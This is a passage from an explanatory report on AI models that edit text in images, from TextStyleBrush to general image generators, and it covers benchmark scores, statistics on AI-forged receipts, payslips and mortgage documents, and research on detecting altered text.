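Translation is a demanding test because the new words are often much longer or shorter than the old ones. To test STEPS, published in September 2026, Thiebaut and colleagues translated the text in 1,000 images into Indonesian and Italian. They measured readability by comparing the intended text with the output of text-reading software, where a score of 1 is a perfect match. STEPS scored 0.69 in both languages. TextDiffuser-2, another diffusion editor, scored 0.65, and MOSTEL scored 0.51 in Indonesian and 0.54 in Italian. STEPS reached just 0.71 even when redrawing the original words, so translation lowered its score only slightly.

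MOSTEL came close to STEPS on a measure of how well the edited image preserved the original's appearance, partly because it sometimes failed to erase the old text, which keeps an image similar to the original. Thiebaut and colleagues also had OpenAI's general AI model GPT-4o rate the translations out of 5. STEPS averaged 3.2 for visual quality in Indonesian and 3.5 in Italian, ahead of all three rivals, though it sometimes drew extra characters. The researchers chose those rivals, which did not include TextStyleBrush, partly because their code was openly available.

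Handwriting generators improved as well. *One-Shot Diffusion Mimicker for Handwritten Text Generation* (2024) reported better imitations from one sample than earlier systems produced from about 15. DiffBrush then did the same for whole lines. Dai and colleagues compared it with an older generator by Davis and colleagues. A text-recognition model trained on DiffBrush's lines misread 9% of characters in real handwriting, compared with 44% for one trained on the older generator's lines.

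### General image models

A user can now replace a word in a photograph by giving a general image model the whole photograph and an instruction in ordinary language. The user doesn't need a specialised editor or have to draw a box around the word.

Lin, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *TextSculptor*, tested ten such models in May 2026, including one of their own, on adding, replacing and removing text. Their accuracy score counts wrong, missing and extra words anywhere in the picture, divides by the number of words that the edit should produce, and subtracts the result from 1, with a minimum of zero. For visual quality, GPT-5.2 answered yes-or-no questions about whether the edit was in the right place, matched the original style and looked physically plausible. The background score compares everything outside the text before and after the edit. These are some of the results for replacing text,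 the task closest to TextStyleBrush's:

| Model | Text accuracy | Visual quality | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedream 4.5 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| TextSculptor | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Bagel | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.77 |

Seedream 4.5 was the most accurate at replacing text but changed the background more than most systems did. It was made by ByteDance, where some of Lin and colleagues work. TextStyleBrush should, in principle, preserve the background better because it redraws only the word box. Adding text was much harder than replacing it, and Seedream 4.5's accuracy fell to 0.59.

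Newer models have overtaken some of these. *From Evaluation to Evolution* (October 2026) scored Seedream 5.0 Pro at 4.291 for editing images with a lot of text, ahead of GPT-Image-2 at 4.132. GPT-Image-2 was slightly better at editing single images in general. It also scored higher for the visual side of its edits on the text tasks, where Seedream's lead came from its handling of the text itself.

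## Did the warnings about forged text prove right, and did withholding the model matter?

The warnings were right that AI would make it easy to forge text in images. By 2026, fraud investigators and software companies were reporting AI-made receipts, payslips and bank statements. When they named the tool used, it was a general image generator, not TextStyleBrush. Facebook's decision to withhold the model therefore probably had little effect on this kind of fraud.

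### What journalists feared in 2021

Most of the press warnings were about altered photographs. Social Media Today imagined someone changing the words on a sign in a political candidate's old college photo to an offensive slogan. TechRadar described nearly the same scene, with a future president or prime minister holding the sign. Both also worried that people would remove watermarks. John raised the possibility of altered billboards in *Facebook's new AI text tool is incredible (and slightly creepy)*, an article for the design site Creative Bloq. Gizmodo worried more generally that people could use the model to trick others or commit crimes.

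These warnings described hypothetical misuse. None of the four articles reported an actual case, and Facebook had not released the model.

The placard scenario was reasonable, since swapping the words on a sign is what TextStyleBrush does. A skilled person could already do this in Photoshop, so the model would mainly have reduced the time and skill needed. The watermark warning fits less well, because removing a watermark means restoring the picture underneath, whereas TextStyleBrush draws a new word in place of the old one. SRNet, from two years earlier, was closer to what these journalists had in mind, because one of its parts erases text and fills the gap.

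### The case for and against a partial release

Detection researchers could learn from the published method what kind of forgery to expect, but other people could also use it to build the model themselves. Withholding the model stopped people who lacked the skill or patience to rebuild it, probably most would-be forgers, but it would not have stopped a well-funded group with its own programmers.

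At least one outside project, deep-text-edit, tried to rebuild the model in a simplified form. Its developers trained it on Imgur5K using Google Colab, a service that runs people's code on Google's computers through a web browser. They left out the soft masks, which had made the results more realistic in Facebook's own tests. So the paper gave outsiders enough to start from without a large laboratory, but the attempt doesn't show that they matched Facebook's quality.

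The harm to detection research is easier to see. The first benchmark for detecting altered scene text, Tampered-IC13, came out in 2022, the year after Facebook's announcement, and all its fakes were made with SRNet (Qu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Tampered Scene Text Detection in the Era of Generative AI*). Another early test set, T-SROIE, used SRNet to replace characters in documents. According to Dhouib, Vanier and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Contrastive Learning for a Similarity-Guided Tampered Document Data Generation Pipeline*, SRNet often leaves clear visual flaws, so many detectors scored almost perfectly on T-SROIE but were of little use against real forgeries.

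TextStyleBrush fakes would probably have been harder for detectors to catch than SRNet's, since people in Facebook's user study mistook them for real images far more often. Detection researchers could have used those images in 2022, but not having them mattered less as better text-editing models became available.

Facebook could have avoided much of this problem by releasing a large set of generated images without the model, much as it did with fake faces for its Deepfake Detection Challenge. The images would have let researchers train detectors without giving anyone a tool for forging new signs.

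### Fake receipts

The most detailed counts are of fake expense receipts, which employees can now make with a general image generator. *Expenses fraud* (2025), an article from the British accountancy body ICAEW, cites a Financial Times report that linked a sharp rise in falsified receipts to the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model came out in 2024, but OpenAI did not open its built-in image generator to users until March 2025, and that date fits the later figures better.

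Those figures come from AppZen, a company that sells software for checking expense claims. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026) reports that none of the fraudulent documents AppZen flagged in March 2025 were AI-made, but 70.8% were by mid-May 2026. ICAEW put the share at about 14% in September 2025. The latest count covers 1,471 AI-made receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, who claimed $148,143 in total, or about $850 per company. The receipts averaged roughly $100 each, compared with $182 for fakes made from older templates.

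The PYMNTS headline is wrong to call this 71% of expense fraud. AppZen counted only fake documents that its own software caught, but expense fraud also includes genuine receipts for personal purchases. AppZen's software may also have become better at spotting AI images over those 14 months, which would raise the share even if employees' behaviour hadn't changed.

In Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, AppZen's technology chief, Kunal Verma, says fake receipts are still "an extremely small percentage" of all receipts submitted. A few people submit many of the fakes. One employee submitted 45, averaging just under $50 each, and the largest total for one person was $12,900.

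A survey for Emburse, another seller of expense software, produced far more alarming results. Emburse's *AI-Generated Receipts Are Here. Expense Controls Need to Catch Up* (2026) reports that 34% of respondents admitted having used AI to make a fake receipt for a business expense. The figure was 40% in the United States and 29% in Britain. The polling company Atomik Research surveyed 1,000 professional workers in each country online in May 2026.

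These figures are survey answers, not detected fakes, and the stated margin of error of 3 points doesn't cover people who misread the question or answered carelessly. Reports also differ on what respondents admitted to. Emburse reports that 19% used a fake to claim more than they had spent. PYMNTS, citing Emburse's press release, reports that 19% invented a purchase and another 15% inflated a real one.

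The survey figure of a third of workers faking receipts is hard to reconcile with Verma's "extremely small percentage". Both could be true if most people did it only once or twice, or if software misses most of the fakes, but the survey figure looks high. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the problem. *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud*, from the Journal of Accountancy, provides some support from a source that does not sell fraud software. It also reports that fraud investigators are finding receipts and other documents that employees made with AI.

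### Payslips and bank statements

Loan fraud can be closer to what TextStyleBrush does, because a borrower may want to change only one figure on a genuine payslip. In *Experian's fraud chief says AI documents 'near impossible' to detect* (Tchetchenian, 2026), Richard Atkinson, who heads fraud and identity for Experian in Australia and New Zealand, says AI-made payslips and bank statements are so convincing that spotting them by eye is "nearing on impossible". He linked the improvement to the release the previous November of "Banana Nano Pro", apparently Google's image model Nano Banana Pro. Atkinson was giving his impression as an expert rather than a count of cases, and Experian sells fraud checks to lenders.

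The day before the interview appeared, Australia's financial crime agency, AUSTRAC, announced that an investigation called Operation Claw had found potentially hundreds of millions of dollars in suspect mortgage lending. That sum covers all the suspect lending and is not an estimate of AI forgery.

Information Age's *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents* (2026) reports that 18% of 1,018 Australian borrowers had used AI to create or alter documents for a mortgage application. The figure comes from an online survey by OurTop10, which the magazine describes as a research platform. This headline also overstates the result, because the survey did not separate false documents from truthful ones. The 18% could include borrowers who had AI draft an honest letter about their job.

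The result also depends heavily on the respondents' ages. The figure was 56% among those aged 14 to 29 and 36% among those aged 30 to 45. The overall figure could be 18% only if about half the sample or more was over 45, so a younger sample would probably have given a higher number.

Karin Verspoor, a computing dean at RMIT University, told Information Age that realistic forgery used to require specialist software or design skills. Withholding TextStyleBrush helped keep that barrier in place in 2021. General image models have since removed it, and someone who wants to alter a payslip now has no reason to use a research model that draws one word at a time.

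None of these figures covers copied handwriting. Forging a note or signature requires imitating a particular person's writing, which faking a receipt does not. Copying handwriting from a single word was the more unusual of TextStyleBrush's abilities, and statistics about printed documents don't measure the harm it has done, in this model or later ones.

### Can detectors cope with new generators?

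Researchers have since done much of the detection work that Facebook called for, but apparently without building on TextStyleBrush. In a 2024 paper, Qu, Zhong and colleagues introduced OSTF, a benchmark with fakes from eight methods for editing text in images, including SRNet, STEFANN and MOSTEL but not TextStyleBrush. Two later detection papers, described below, don't cite Facebook's model.

To make the OSTF benchmark, the team picked the most convincing fakes and retouched them by hand, which left 5,018 altered words in 1,980 images. Each detector is trained on one of the benchmark's nine sets and tested on all nine, so most tests involve an editing tool or image source that was absent from its training set.

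Detectors often do much worse on text forged with an unfamiliar editor because they have learned the traces of one particular editor. To address this, the team blurred or compressed randomly chosen words to change their texture very slightly, then trained the detector to find them. This teaches it to look for odd texture in general. The detector also compared each word with a learned description of genuine text. The method raised the average F-score, which balances catching fakes against raising false alarms, by 27.88 points on a 100-point scale.

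A simpler approach is to show the picture to a general vision-language model, which processes both images and text, and ask whether anyone has altered the words. Vidit, Korshunov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Detecting Text Manipulation in Images using Vision Language Models*, using 2,238 images from OSTF and 1,572 from FantasyID, a set of invented identity cards. Its makers printed the cards on plastic, photographed them and altered the text in some of the photographs. Each score below is the average of the F-scores for genuine and altered images, where 1 is perfect.

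| Detector | OSTF | FantasyID |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| TruFor | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| FakeShield | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| SIDA | 0.47 | 0.34 |

GPT-4o and Qwen are general models that received only a written instruction. The other three are specialised detectors of altered images. FakeShield and SIDA were trained on little altered text, and their ability to detect altered objects didn't carry over to it. GPT-4o's score on the identity cards fell to 0.62 when it received smaller images, and it called every card manipulated when the instructions did not explain that the cards were invented.

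Qu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *TextShield-R1*, built a much larger benchmark, with 45,971 fake and 45,514 real images in 16 languages. The images include documents, scene text and identity cards, and the fakes come from ten forgery techniques, including GPT-4o's image generator. They built their detector, also called TextShield-R1, on a smaller Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. They first trained it to spot altered objects in ordinary photographs, because good examples of such alterations are plentiful. They then trained it on text images, with rewards for giving the right verdict, finding the altered area and reading the altered words.

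The detector classifies each image as real, partly altered or wholly generated. The table compares the detector with the same Qwen model after ordinary training on the benchmark's images.

| Correct verdicts (%) | TextShield-R1 | Qwen, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 88.1 | 79.1 |
| Unseen forgery methods | 88.8 | 73.6 |
| Unseen languages | 85.5 | 85.1 |
| Unseen image sources | 72.9 | 71.1 |

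The result for unseen methods is encouraging but is weak evidence about new generators. The three methods that Qu and colleagues kept out of training were SRNet, ControlNet and TextDiffuser-2, which were all at least two years old by then, and did not include GPT-4o. Unfamiliar image sources were a bigger problem, and the new training method raised the score on them by less than two points.

Without extra training, GPT-4o got only 51.7% of verdicts right on the standard test. This score isn't directly comparable with its 0.86 in the earlier study, because here it had three answers to choose from and a different set of images.

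Detectors of wholly AI-generated images also have trouble with documents. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) took 545 photographs of documents and 545 of ordinary scenes, and used the same image models to make a fake version of each. They set six existing detectors to accept 95% of real images. DDA, the detector that caught the most fakes, flagged 73% of the fake scenes and 59% of the fake documents. Across all six, the average AUC (the probability that a detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image) was about 7 percentage points lower on documents than on scenes.

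Fu and colleagues attribute this partly to the large blank areas in documents, which give a detector little evidence. Areas dense with text gave better evidence. Training on documents closed only part of the gap.

DDA caught more than half of the fake documents, so PYMNTS goes too far when it claims that an AI-made receipt leaves nothing to detect in the image. But a detector like this would be a poor way to screen receipts. If 10 of a company's 10,000 receipts were fake, a detector with DDA's rates would catch about 6 of them and wrongly flag about 500 genuine receipts. In AppZen's *AI-generated fake receipts*, Verma accepts that there is "no single, foolproof way" to detect the latest fakes, and describes using several models together.

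For receipts and payslips, it is often better to check the claim against a record the forger can't edit. An employer can match a receipt to a card payment. Angel Zhong, a finance professor at RMIT, suggests in Information Age that Australian lenders could ask the tax office to confirm that a borrower's stated income is roughly right, without the lender seeing the full tax record. These checks work whichever generator made the document. A photograph of a politician's placard has no such record to check against, so the image may be the only evidence unless somebody finds the original. Better detectors would therefore help most with forgeries like this, the kind journalists worried about in 2021.
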